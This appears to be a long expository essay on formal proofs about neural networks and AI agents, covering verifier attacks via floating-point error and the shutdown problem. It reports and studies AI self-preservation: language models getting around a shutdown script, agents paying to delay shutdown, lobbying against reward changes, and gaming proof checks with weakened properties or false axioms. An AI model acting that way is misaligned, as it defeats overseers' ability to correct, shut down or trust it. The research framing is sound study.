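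The sentence classifiers come closest to language. One of them detects when people ask whether they are talking to a robot. Sentence-BERT, a separate program, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that reads 30 numbers. The proof therefore depends on the axiom that the numbers for a new rewording of the sentence will fall inside the box, which is a claim about both people's choice of words and Sentence-BERT.

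More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. In one set of photo classifiers trained to make proofs easier, the standard network labelled 83.5% of test photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, the verifier could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per photo, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of photos for the wider network and 6.6% for the standard one.

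GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16. Even if a verifier were fast enough for a model that large, it would need a formula for "this answer misleads the reader" to replace "the label stays the same", and nobody has one. Proposals for proofs about a whole AI system and the world around it face the same problems of scale and missing formulas.

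### Networks that failed after a proof

The calculations with a and b used exact numbers. For a real network, the corresponding axiom is that the computer evaluates the network's formula exactly. That axiom is false for much the same reason as Bentley's, because networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the 32-bit version). In that format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Two programs can therefore run the same network and get different outputs because they add the numbers in a different order.

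Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to attack image classifiers. They chose images for which a verifier, MIPVerify, had declared the network robust, meaning that no small change to the pixels could alter the label. The attack had three steps:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier only just declared the network robust. Darkening it by roughly another ten-millionth would have changed the verdict.
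2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that left the correct label with the smallest lead over the others.
3. They added tiny random changes, of about two ten-millionths per pixel, until the rounding errors made another label win.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two data sets, using five programs to run the network, for a total of 320 cases. They got a wrong label in 82 cases, including at least eight with each program. The worst program, which used a fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

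An ordinary image is unlikely to lie this close to the edge, so these errors would seldom matter by chance. But people prove robustness largely to protect against attackers, who can deliberately search for such images.

A verifier with looser bounds did better against this attack. CROWN, an earlier relative of the 2026 winner, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images in one data set but for none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claim about them. Its loose bounds acted as an unintended safety margin. When Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the image, they fooled CROWN too.

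In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed networks that exploit rounding inside the verifier to make it calculate the wrong robustness. Careful arithmetic in the verifier solves only part of the problem, because an attacker can design a network that behaves properly in exact arithmetic but swaps its two labels in one particular computing environment. A verifier that checks only the exact formula will approve that network.

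Jia and Rinard point out that proving robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary guarantees nothing, because an attacker can design a network that magnifies the errors. A sounder method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, by enough to cover the errors of the program that runs the network. The proof then holds only for programs whose errors are that small. Another method restricts the network to coarse steps, such as multiples of 0.01, so that rounding to the nearest step removes any smaller error. Jia and Rinard want developers of verifiers to state which ways of running a network their results cover, much as Hoare advised for overflow.

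Ladner and colleagues note that, as of 2026, many verification methods still implicitly assume exact arithmetic. The competition's organisers decide whether a counterexample is genuine by running the network with one fixed version of the software. Anybody can repeat that check, but another version could give a different answer for inputs very close to the edge.

### Proofs from an understanding of the network

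All these verifiers work from the network's formula and use no information about what the network has learned to do. A proof that used this information could be much shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what calculation it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this understanding shortens proofs on a small task, in which a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest.

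They trained 151 small transformers on the task, each from a different random start, and wrote 102 proof strategies. Each strategy calculates a percentage from the weights of any such network and includes an argument that the network's true accuracy can't be lower. The property proved is therefore a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, which allows for some mistakes, unlike robustness around a single photo.

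The networks give each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 with every increase of 1, so the largest number dominates, and then they copy that number to the output. The table shows how much of this mechanism the proofs used, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
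| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the fact that larger numbers get more weight | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for tracking shared inputs | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because of how these networks combine numbers. Take the input 7, 12, 40, 25. Suppose the network is right about every input that keeps the 40, keeps the 25 at the end and fills the remaining places using at most one other number from the original, such as 7, 7, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25. Then it must also be right about the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter, with a loss of less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses 25 more points.

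The drop to 34.9% comes from the same fault as in the interval calculation. Two parts of the network depend on the same number, but the proof allows that number to take a different value in each part. The better proof moves most of what depends on the number into one place before finding the worst case.

Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter when the simplified description was closer to what the network did. Researchers can therefore use the bound to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites later work on it by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

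The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the many small numbers in a network that seem to follow no pattern. A proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1. If they are independent and each sign is equally likely, the total is typically about 0.1. When the researchers simplified several parts of a one-layer network separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established nothing useful. They expect errors to build up across layers too, and suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case.

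### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, has tried to develop such estimates, which it calls heuristic arguments. The basic rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are not.

In the small network, suppose a is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, b is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and the two are independent. Each then has a variance of 0.2²/12 = 1/300. The variances of independent quantities add up, and doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so h1 = 2a − b has a variance of 5/300 and h2 = a + b has a variance of 2/300. If we presume that h1 and h2 are independent, the output h1 − h2 has a variance of 7/300 and typically lies about 0.15 from its average. We can revise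 this estimate by taking into account that h1 and h2 share their inputs. The output is then a − 2b, which has a variance of 1/300 + 4/300 = 5/300 and typically lies about 0.13 from its average.

A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it, none of which has to be conclusive, and returns an estimate. More arguments should make the estimate better. In principle, this method could estimate the chance of a failure too rare to turn up in tests, for networks far too large for a proof.

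The weakness of the estimate is that a missing argument can make it wrong in either direction. When the interval calculation ignored the shared inputs, its bound was too loose but still true. The estimate that ignored them was too high, and with other weights it could have been too low. An estimate of the risk from an AI system could likewise be far too low if two safeguards share an unnoticed fault. Training or an attacker could also produce the kind of hidden connection that the presumption of independence leaves out.

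In 2022 ARC's researchers had no estimator that met all their requirements, and listed finding one as an open problem. They had an estimator for a simple class of calculations, but explained why they considered it inadequate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. An estimator that can predict that its estimates for some class of networks will usually be 10% too low should already have raised them. The 2024 paper was still about what a good estimator would be, and was far from providing a method for certifying a language model.

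### Proofs that machines check and write

Neural network verifiers have bugs too. The 2026 competition discouraged guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers still judged that 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94.

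The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for the answer "proved". If a tool wrongly reports a proof, they find out only when another tool produces a counterexample.

A machine-checked proof removes this difficulty. The verifier writes out its reasoning in steps so small that a separate, much simpler program can check each one. People then need to trust the checker but not the verifier. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) describes a similar practice for conventional software, a competition that evaluates both verifiers and validators, which are programs that check the evidence a verifier gives for its answer. For neural networks, Ladner and colleagues describe requiring verifiers to supply proofs as a longer-term goal.

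With a reliable checker, it doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof, which is becoming important because AI systems now do much of the writing. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write the tool Vibecheck over two months. It came second in 2026, settling 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Despite this good test record, Vibecheck could still have given a false "proved" on a problem where no other tool found a counterexample, an error that machine-checkable proofs would rule out.

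Language models also write proofs directly in the languages that proof checkers accept, and they became much better at this during 2025 and 2026. This reduces the work in a step that used to take specialists months or years, and makes it practical to prove properties of programs that nobody would have paid a specialist to verify.

A proof checker doesn't test whether the property is the right one or whether the axioms are true, so an AI system asked to produce a proof could pass the check by weakening the property or adding false or contradictory axioms. Someone who understands the real system therefore still has to read the property and the axioms, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

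Making proofs easier to write doesn't make their axioms more likely to be true. A proof checker would have accepted Bentley's proof about binary search despite its false axiom, whether a person or a language model had written it.

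## Revising the axioms or the design when the proof fails

When a proof fails, the system may not have the property, the axioms may be too weak to imply it, the property may misstate what people want, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. Suppose an engineer tries to prove that the robot vacuum's battery never runs out while it is away from its charger, and her software reports a counterexample. She can find the cause by asking three questions in order.

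| Question | If the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the axioms allow this case? | The prover lost some information when it simplified the problem | The robot has 1 unit of charge and is 3 metres away, which its program never lets happen |
| Can the real system do this? | The axioms are too weak, and one is missing | A closed door strands the robot, but this home has no doors |
| Would anybody mind? | The property misstates what people want | The battery runs flat in the cupboard where the customer keeps the robot over the winter |

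If all three answers are yes, the system lacks the property and she has to change the design, perhaps by keeping the robot on its charger's side of every door. She can't ask these questions without a counterexample. If the software runs out of time, it might have been close to either a proof or a counterexample.

### Letting the counterexample choose the detail

Software can answer the first question by itself, using counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method that *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) credits to Clarke and others. The software starts with a very coarse formal model and adds detail only where a false counterexample shows that the model needs it.

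Suppose a robot circles a ring-shaped corridor of 1,000 squares, numbered 0 to 999. It starts on square 0 and always moves two squares forward, so from square 998 it returns to 0. Square 501 has stairs, and we want to prove that the robot never reaches them.

1. The software sorts the squares into two groups, "stairs" and "elsewhere". It allows a move between groups if any square in one leads to any square in the other. Square 499 leads to 501, so "elsewhere" leads to "stairs".
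2. It checks the property and finds a counterexample, in which the robot starts elsewhere and its first move takes it to the stairs.
3. It replays this in the detailed formal model. The first move from square 0 leads to square 2, so the counterexample is spurious.
4. It looks for the confusion. The coarse model treated square 0, where the robot starts, like square 499, which is next to the stairs in the robot's steps. The software separates them by splitting "elsewhere" into even and odd squares.
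5. It checks again. Even squares lead only to even squares, so the robot never reaches the stairs. The proof needs three groups instead of 1,000 squares.

A robot that started on square 1 would reach the stairs after 250 moves, and no refinement could remove that counterexample. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025) shows that if the software always takes the shortest counterexample first, it eventually finds a real one whenever one exists. But if the system is correct and has infinitely many states, the software may keep refining forever.

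The choice of split also affects the number of rounds. Software that separated only the square where the replay broke down would split off square 0, then square 2, then square 4, and need 500 rounds. *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009) notes that for ordinary programs, finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard. No known method stays fast as programs grow, so tools use rules of thumb.

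The software can add all this detail without any observation of the world, because the detail comes from a formal model it already has. The engineer, however, has to check that her home has no doors before she can add an axiom for that reason.

### Learning from a counterexample, or defining it away

One can rescue almost any theorem by excluding enough cases. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined this tactic in *Proofs and Refutations*, an invented classroom discussion of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher proves the formula by removing one face, stretching the rest flat and counting what is left. A pupil then offers a counterexample, a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

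Another pupil replies that a hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It saves the formula, but the class learns nothing about why the formula holds, and the next odd solid will need another change to the definition. The teacher instead looks for the step in the proof that fails. A hollow cube with one face removed can't be stretched flat, so the teacher makes that step a condition of the theorem.

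The engineer with the closed door has the same choice. She could declare that a robot behind a closed door is "in storage" and doesn't count. Or she could find the step that failed, that the robot can always get a metre closer to its charger, and make it an axiom. This would rule out closed doors and also a suitcase in the hallway, which she may never have thought of.

She must then check the new axiom in real homes. A design change can also make axioms she checked earlier false. If she fits a larger battery, the robot gets heavier, and one unit of charge may no longer move it a metre.

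### An agent with an off button

A longer series of revisions concerns an agent that people can switch off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They study a simple case, in which programmers have given an agent a utility function for its normal work, suspect that it contains mistakes, and want a working shutdown button. They set five requirements:

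1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal utility.

An obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can also give up one point's worth of work to change that chance. The table shows its expected utility, with the best choice in bold.

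| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Cut the chance of a press to 10% | Raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will give something up to prevent the button press if the reward is too low, and to cause it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is too high. The reward needed for balance may also change over time. If the agent wins a lottery and its normal work is suddenly worth 50 points, a reward of 10 is far too low.

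Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference recalculates the reward to keep the balance. After a press, the agent gets

```
(utility of shutting down) + (normal utility expected if there is no press)
                           − (shutdown utility expected if there is a press)
```

The agent now expects the same total utility whether or not the button is pressed, whatever it does first. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down when it should, and that it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance that the button is pressed. But they also find two counterexamples to the requirements.

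In one example, the agent writes software for heavy building machinery. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take slightly more work. The agent's expected total equals its normal utility given no press, so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and the extra work is never worthwhile. This violates requirement 4.

In the other, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin then lands heads in every case without a press, so the agent values this plan at 10 points and builds the arm. This violates requirement 3. The proof that the agent won't give up value to influence the button is still valid, because it covers only actions that lower this value, and the arm raises it.

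The coin example seems to show a fault in the design, and Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about "if there is no press" might repair it. The machinery example may show a fault in the requirements. An agent can't act exactly like a maximiser of normal utility until the button is pressed and also give up some of that utility to build obedient machines. Nor should it put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else, since it might then use vast resources to check its button again and again. Soares and colleagues had no design that met all five requirements, and wondered whether a solution would have to abandon utility maximisation. The next section covers Holtman's design, which takes a different approach.

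One can also revise the property. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving the agent the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes human control, it switches itself off instead of doing harm. This gives up requirement 3. One objection is that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

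### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is difficult to design. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six axioms that the first theorem relies on.

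| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Menu-independence | Other available options don't affect which of two the agent prefers |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in circles |
| Monotonicity | A higher chance of the better lottery is at least as good |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between two things the agent values equally changes nothing |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account now |
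| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent cares about what results, and not about whether it tampered with the button |

The theorem applies when the agent can raise or lower the chance of a press. If it prefers some lottery it expects without a press to some lottery it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press. The central step of the proof is that tampering raises the chance of the lottery the agent prefers and, under the last axiom, the agent is not averse to the tampering itself.

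Thornley's theorems also suggest that such agents will often tamper even when they have to give something up to do it, and that more patient agents will give up more. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day it runs and nothing after shutdown. If it values each day half as much as the day before, its future is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points. If it values each day 99% as much as the day before, its future is worth 100 points, so it would give up as many as 100 points to stay on.

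Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it applies to an agent that people have asked to shut down. A request is evidence that staying on will end badly, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about what people want is also unlikely to satisfy the last axiom, because ignoring a request differs from never having received one. Thornley argues that an aversion to tampering with the button would be hard to train. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe after a clear warning, and that this claim needs a separate argument.

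Experiments give some support to both. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt asked the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. That suggests much of the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. However, no task in the study involved serious harm, and a more capable agent with more at stake might behave differently.

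### Giving up completeness

An agent escapes Thornley's theorem if it has no preference between running and shutting down. If its preferences are complete, meaning it can compare any two options, having no preference means being indifferent, and a small bonus for either option creates a preference. If the robot vacuum is indifferent between stopping after an hour with 5 points and stopping after two hours with 9, it prefers stopping after an hour with 6 points to stopping after two hours with 9. The theorem applies again, and the robot will try to get itself switched off early.

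*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore gives up completeness. Its agents satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of a run, from start to shutdown. A POST agent prefers a one-hour run that scores 6 points to one that scores 5, but has no preference between either of these and a two-hour run that scores 9. These are preferential gaps, like the one between the piano and the painting.

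Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions together imply a property that later work calls Neutrality. Roughly, the agent never gives up anything to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. The following choice comes from a test for language models.

| | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
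| Write a script that delays shutdown | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each length, finds that the script makes its work worse no matter when shutdown comes, and does nothing.

### Training agents to satisfy POST

POST is now an axiom about the agent, so somebody has to make it true and check it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. A run ends after a fixed number of moves, unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays a series of runs on the same board, and its reward in run number i is

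```
λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (value of coins collected) / (most it could collect in a run of that length)
```

Here k is the number of lengths available, n is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the length the agent has just chosen, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and both runs so far were long. A third long run multiplies the score by 0.9¹ = 0.9, and a short one by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent does best by choosing both lengths equally often, but it can't alternate between them because it can't tell which run it is in. Its best policy is therefore to choose at random.

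The researchers measure usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They measure neutrality as the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, the entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same one, about 0.47 if it splits 90 to 10, and 1 if it splits evenly. The simple agents learned to score well on both measures.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this to neural networks and tested them on boards not seen in training. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. With an ordinary reward, the agents scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness. With the new reward, they scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. The rise in usefulness was unexpected, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from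 overfitting to the training boards.

They also trained four open language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters on 2,048 written scenarios. Each described a task and asked the model to choose when it would be shut down and whether to deliver the stronger or weaker piece of work. On 500 new scenarios, neutrality rose to between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would average about 0.90, because the estimate uses only eight answers per scenario. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

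They then offered choices that had not appeared in training, like the one with the script. A perfectly neutral agent would never give anything up to delay shutdown.

| Language model | Paid to delay shutdown, ordinary training | With the new reward | Ordinary training, when delay gains little | With the new reward, when delay gains little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
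| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The rates fell for all four, but on the main test every language model still paid in most of its answers. If Thornley's proof is valid, at least one of its premises is false of these models. gpt-oss-20b probably satisfies POST on the kind of scenario it trained on, where its neutrality of 0.88 was close to the maximum the test could show. Either POST fails once the outcomes are uncertain, or one of the further conditions fails.

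Any randomness that training might have added can't be the whole explanation for Qwen and Granite, since randomness alone would not push a rate from above 50% to below it. All four models also still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved their work at some length without making it worse at another.

An earlier version of the paper reported much larger effects with two other language models. The average chance of paying to delay shutdown fell from 62% to 30% in one and from 42% to 23% in the other. In October 2026 Cullen and colleagues announced that the order of the options had partly driven some of their earlier results. They replaced those results with the figures above, using larger models, random order and some reasoning before each answer. Because the models and the method changed together, it is unclear how much of the earlier effect came from the order.

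### What could still go wrong

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it can make an agent collect less reward. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 100, while a POST agent picks a length at random and averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because that measure only compares runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but reply that agents in real use will mostly face uncertain shutdown times, and that a neutral agent can then work well at every length without trying to change the odds of each. They have yet to test whether such agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

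It is also unclear whether the trained preferences would last. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good values, because the length of a run is easy to observe, which lets training give accurate rewards, and because a simple rule may carry over well to new situations. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing POST with other rules. So far they have asked language models about imaginary shutdowns, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that such answers predict what an agent does in its work. None of the reported tests involved training the agents on further tasks to see whether POST survived.

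An agent might also leave its own shutdown button alone but build other agents that resist shutdown. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors concedes that POST alone doesn't prevent this. If building such agents improved the work at every trajectory length, a POST agent would build them. The reply is that the easiest agent to build is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. Building a capable agent without neutrality would probably take a training process that people could notice, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide the attempt in order to avoid an early shutdown. But Neutrality doesn't settle whether the agent would hide the attempt when hiding requires no sacrifice, so meeting the requirement about building other agents, which utility indifference failed in 2015, still depends on people watching.

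## A complete case: an agent whose reward function people can change

Soares and colleagues wondered whether an agent with a reliable off button would have to give up maximising utility. The agent in Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) still maximises utility, but with a modified utility function. People can replace its whole reward function while it runs, and a replacement can be an order to switch off. Holtman sets out the design's axioms, gives a proof, and sketches the building that would house the computer.

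### The agent and its input terminal

In Holtman's example the agent runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Its first reward function gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After six steps people decide they no longer want petrol cars and use an input terminal to send a new reward function, which gives −2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. The agent can delay this decision by L steps if it builds only nine petrol cars in a step and spends the savings on lobbying.

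An agent that simply maximises its expected points, using whatever reward function is in force at each step, will lobby, because each step before the change is worth 20 points and each step after it is worth 10. If L is 1, lobbying once gives up one car, worth 2 points, and turns a 10-point step into a 20-point step. In simulations of 25 steps, this agent lobbied at every value of L above zero that Holtman tried. At L = 2 and above, people never sent the new function.

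To prevent this, Holtman first divides the state of the world into three parts:

- i is the reward function that the terminal is sending now.
- p is the one it was sending a step earlier.
- x is everything else, including the factory, the people, and the metal and plastic of the terminal itself.

He writes a state as ipx and the next state as i′p′x′. The agent then maximises a fixed formula that looks up the current reward function and adds a correction, which he calls a balancing term:

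```
reward for one step = i(x, x') + Vₚ(ipx) − Vᵢ(ipx)
```

Here i(x, x′) is the score that the current reward function gives to the change from x to x′. Vᵢ(ipx) is the highest total score an agent could expect from this state onwards if i stayed in force permanently, and Vₚ(ipx) is the same for p. When nobody has sent a new reward function, i and p are the same and the correction is zero.

Suppose people send a new reward function when the old one would have been worth 10 points from then on.

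| What people send | What it is worth from then on | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A function worth less | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 |
| A function worth a fortune | 1,000,000 | 10 − 1,000,000 = −999,990 | 10 |

The agent gains nothing by preventing the change or by tricking somebody into sending a reward function that gives higher rewards. With the correction, it never lobbied in this simulated factory, whatever the value of L.

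The idea comes from Armstrong's utility indifference, but Holtman calculates the correction in the state where the change happens. This deals with the coin example from the last section. After tails, the agent is compensated with what it would have earned after tails under the old reward function, which is nothing, rather than with the value of heads. It therefore gains nothing from an arm that presses the button.

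### Two axioms and two properties

Holtman needs two axioms, C1 and C2, to prove two properties, S1 and S2. P(i′p′x′ | ipx, a) is the probability that action a leads from state ipx to state i′p′x′, and π is the agent's policy.

```
C1:  if P(i'p'x' | ipx, a) > 0, then p' = i
C2:  P(x' | i₁p₁x, a) = P(x' | i₂p₂x, a)
S1:  π(ipx) = πᵢ(ipx)
S2:  π¹(ipx) = π²(ipx)
```

C1 means that the terminal correctly remembers which reward function was in force one step ago.

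C2 means that the reward function in the agent's computer affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. If a display wired to the computer's memory showed customers the current function, it would violate C2, because customers could react to the function before the agent acted. A display on the terminal would not violate C2, since the terminal belongs to x. Holtman admits that C2 is surprisingly hard to state unambiguously.

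In S1, πᵢ is the policy of an agent whose reward function is permanently i. S1 means that Holtman's agent always takes the same action as that agent would. It therefore pursues its current goal as if people would never change its reward function.

S2 compares two worlds that are identical except for what determines the terminal's next signal. The owners might determine it in one, and a coin toss or even the agent itself in the other. The agent acts the same way in both, so it is indifferent to what controls the signal. S1 depends on C1, and S2 depends on both axioms.

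### The proof

Holtman uses induction on the number of steps the agent has left. He proves two claims together, for every state:

- Value: the most the agent can expect is Vₚ(ipx), what it would expect if the previous reward function had stayed in force.
- Choice: the agent takes the action that an agent with reward function i for good would take.

In the example with 10 and 6 points, the agent's expected total after the change is still 10, but the agent now works toward the new goal.

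With no steps left, every total is zero, so the claim about value is true. Now assume that it is true with n steps left, and suppose the agent has n + 1. For each action, the agent averages the following sum over the possible next states:

```
i(x, x') + Vₚ(ipx) − Vᵢ(ipx) + γ × (value of i'p'x' with n steps left)
```

The number γ is a little less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

1. By assumption, the value of the next state is what reward function p′ would earn from there.
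2. By C1, p′ is i in every next state that can occur. The next state is therefore worth what the current function i would earn from there, whichever new function i′ may have arrived. This is the step that removes the agent's interest in the terminal.
3. The correction Vₚ(ipx) − Vᵢ(ipx) is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best.
4. What remains is the score from i now plus γ times what i would earn later. An agent with i for good maximises exactly this, so both agents take the same action. That proves the claim about choice for n + 1 steps.
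5. The maximum of what remains is Vᵢ(ipx), by definition. Adding the correction gives Vᵢ + Vₚ − Vᵢ = Vₚ, which proves the claim about value for n + 1 steps. This step relies on C1 again, although Holtman doesn't mention it.

To extend the result to an agent that runs for ever, he lets n grow without limit, which works if γ is below 1 and the rewards have a fixed bound. The published proof appears to contain a slip here, which a proof checker would have caught. It gives the agent's value as Vᵢ, but the induction gives Vₚ. In the example, that is the difference between 6 and 10. The theorem still holds, because S1 follows from Vₚ by the same steps as before. S1 wouldn't follow from Vᵢ, because the value of the next state would then depend on which function had arrived, and the agent would care which one did.

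If C1 fails, the agent can have a reason to prevent a change to its reward function. Suppose a faulty terminal overwrites p as soon as a new function arrives, so that p always equals i. The correction is then always zero, so the agent loses 4 points when the change takes it from 10 points to 6, and it will give up almost 4 points to prevent the change.

Proving S2 requires a second, similar induction. By S1, the agent acts as if i were permanent. The rewards it plans for then depend only on x, and by C2, how x changes depends only on x and the agent's actions. The probabilities of the signals add up to 1 and drop out of the calculation, so what determines them doesn't matter.

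### Learning agents that satisfy the axioms by construction

So far the agent has known every probability exactly. Holtman then designs a more realistic agent with limited memory and imperfect sensors. It keeps an estimate X of the state of the world, learns from experience to predict what happens next, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. It makes its plans in a learned formal model of this form:

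```
P(i'p'X' | ipX, a) = signal(i' | ipX, a) × rest(X' | X, a)     if p' = i
                   = 0                                         otherwise
```

Training produces the two prediction functions, "signal" and "rest", but it can't change how the formula combines them. C1 is true because of the zero in the second line, and C2 is true because "rest" never receives i or p as an input. Both axioms are therefore true by construction in the model the agent plans with, so S2 holds from the start, even before the agent has learned anything.

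S2 holds even if the axioms are false in the real world. The real terminal could send a random p, and the agent would act exactly as before. For these two axioms, the engineer only has to check that the program contains this formula. She doesn't need thousands of trials like the ones she ran on the dirt sensor.

This guarantee is narrow, though, because S2 concerns how the agent uses its predictions, and they may be wrong. If customers can in fact see the reward function and react to it, the agent will mispredict their behaviour, because "rest" cannot represent the connection. Holtman speculates that some learning systems would make more mistakes if C1 and C2 were false in the real world, so it may still be safer to build a terminal that satisfies them. S1 also becomes weaker, because it now compares the learning agent with an otherwise identical one whose reward function is permanent, and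 both could be incompetent.

The proof also assumes that the agent considers every possible sequence of actions. With three actions and 25 steps there are about 850 billion sequences, so a practical agent would have to estimate Vₚ and Vᵢ, and its errors need not cancel. If it estimated the old function's worth at 10.5 points when it was really 10, it would gain half a point from a change and so have a small reason to cause one.

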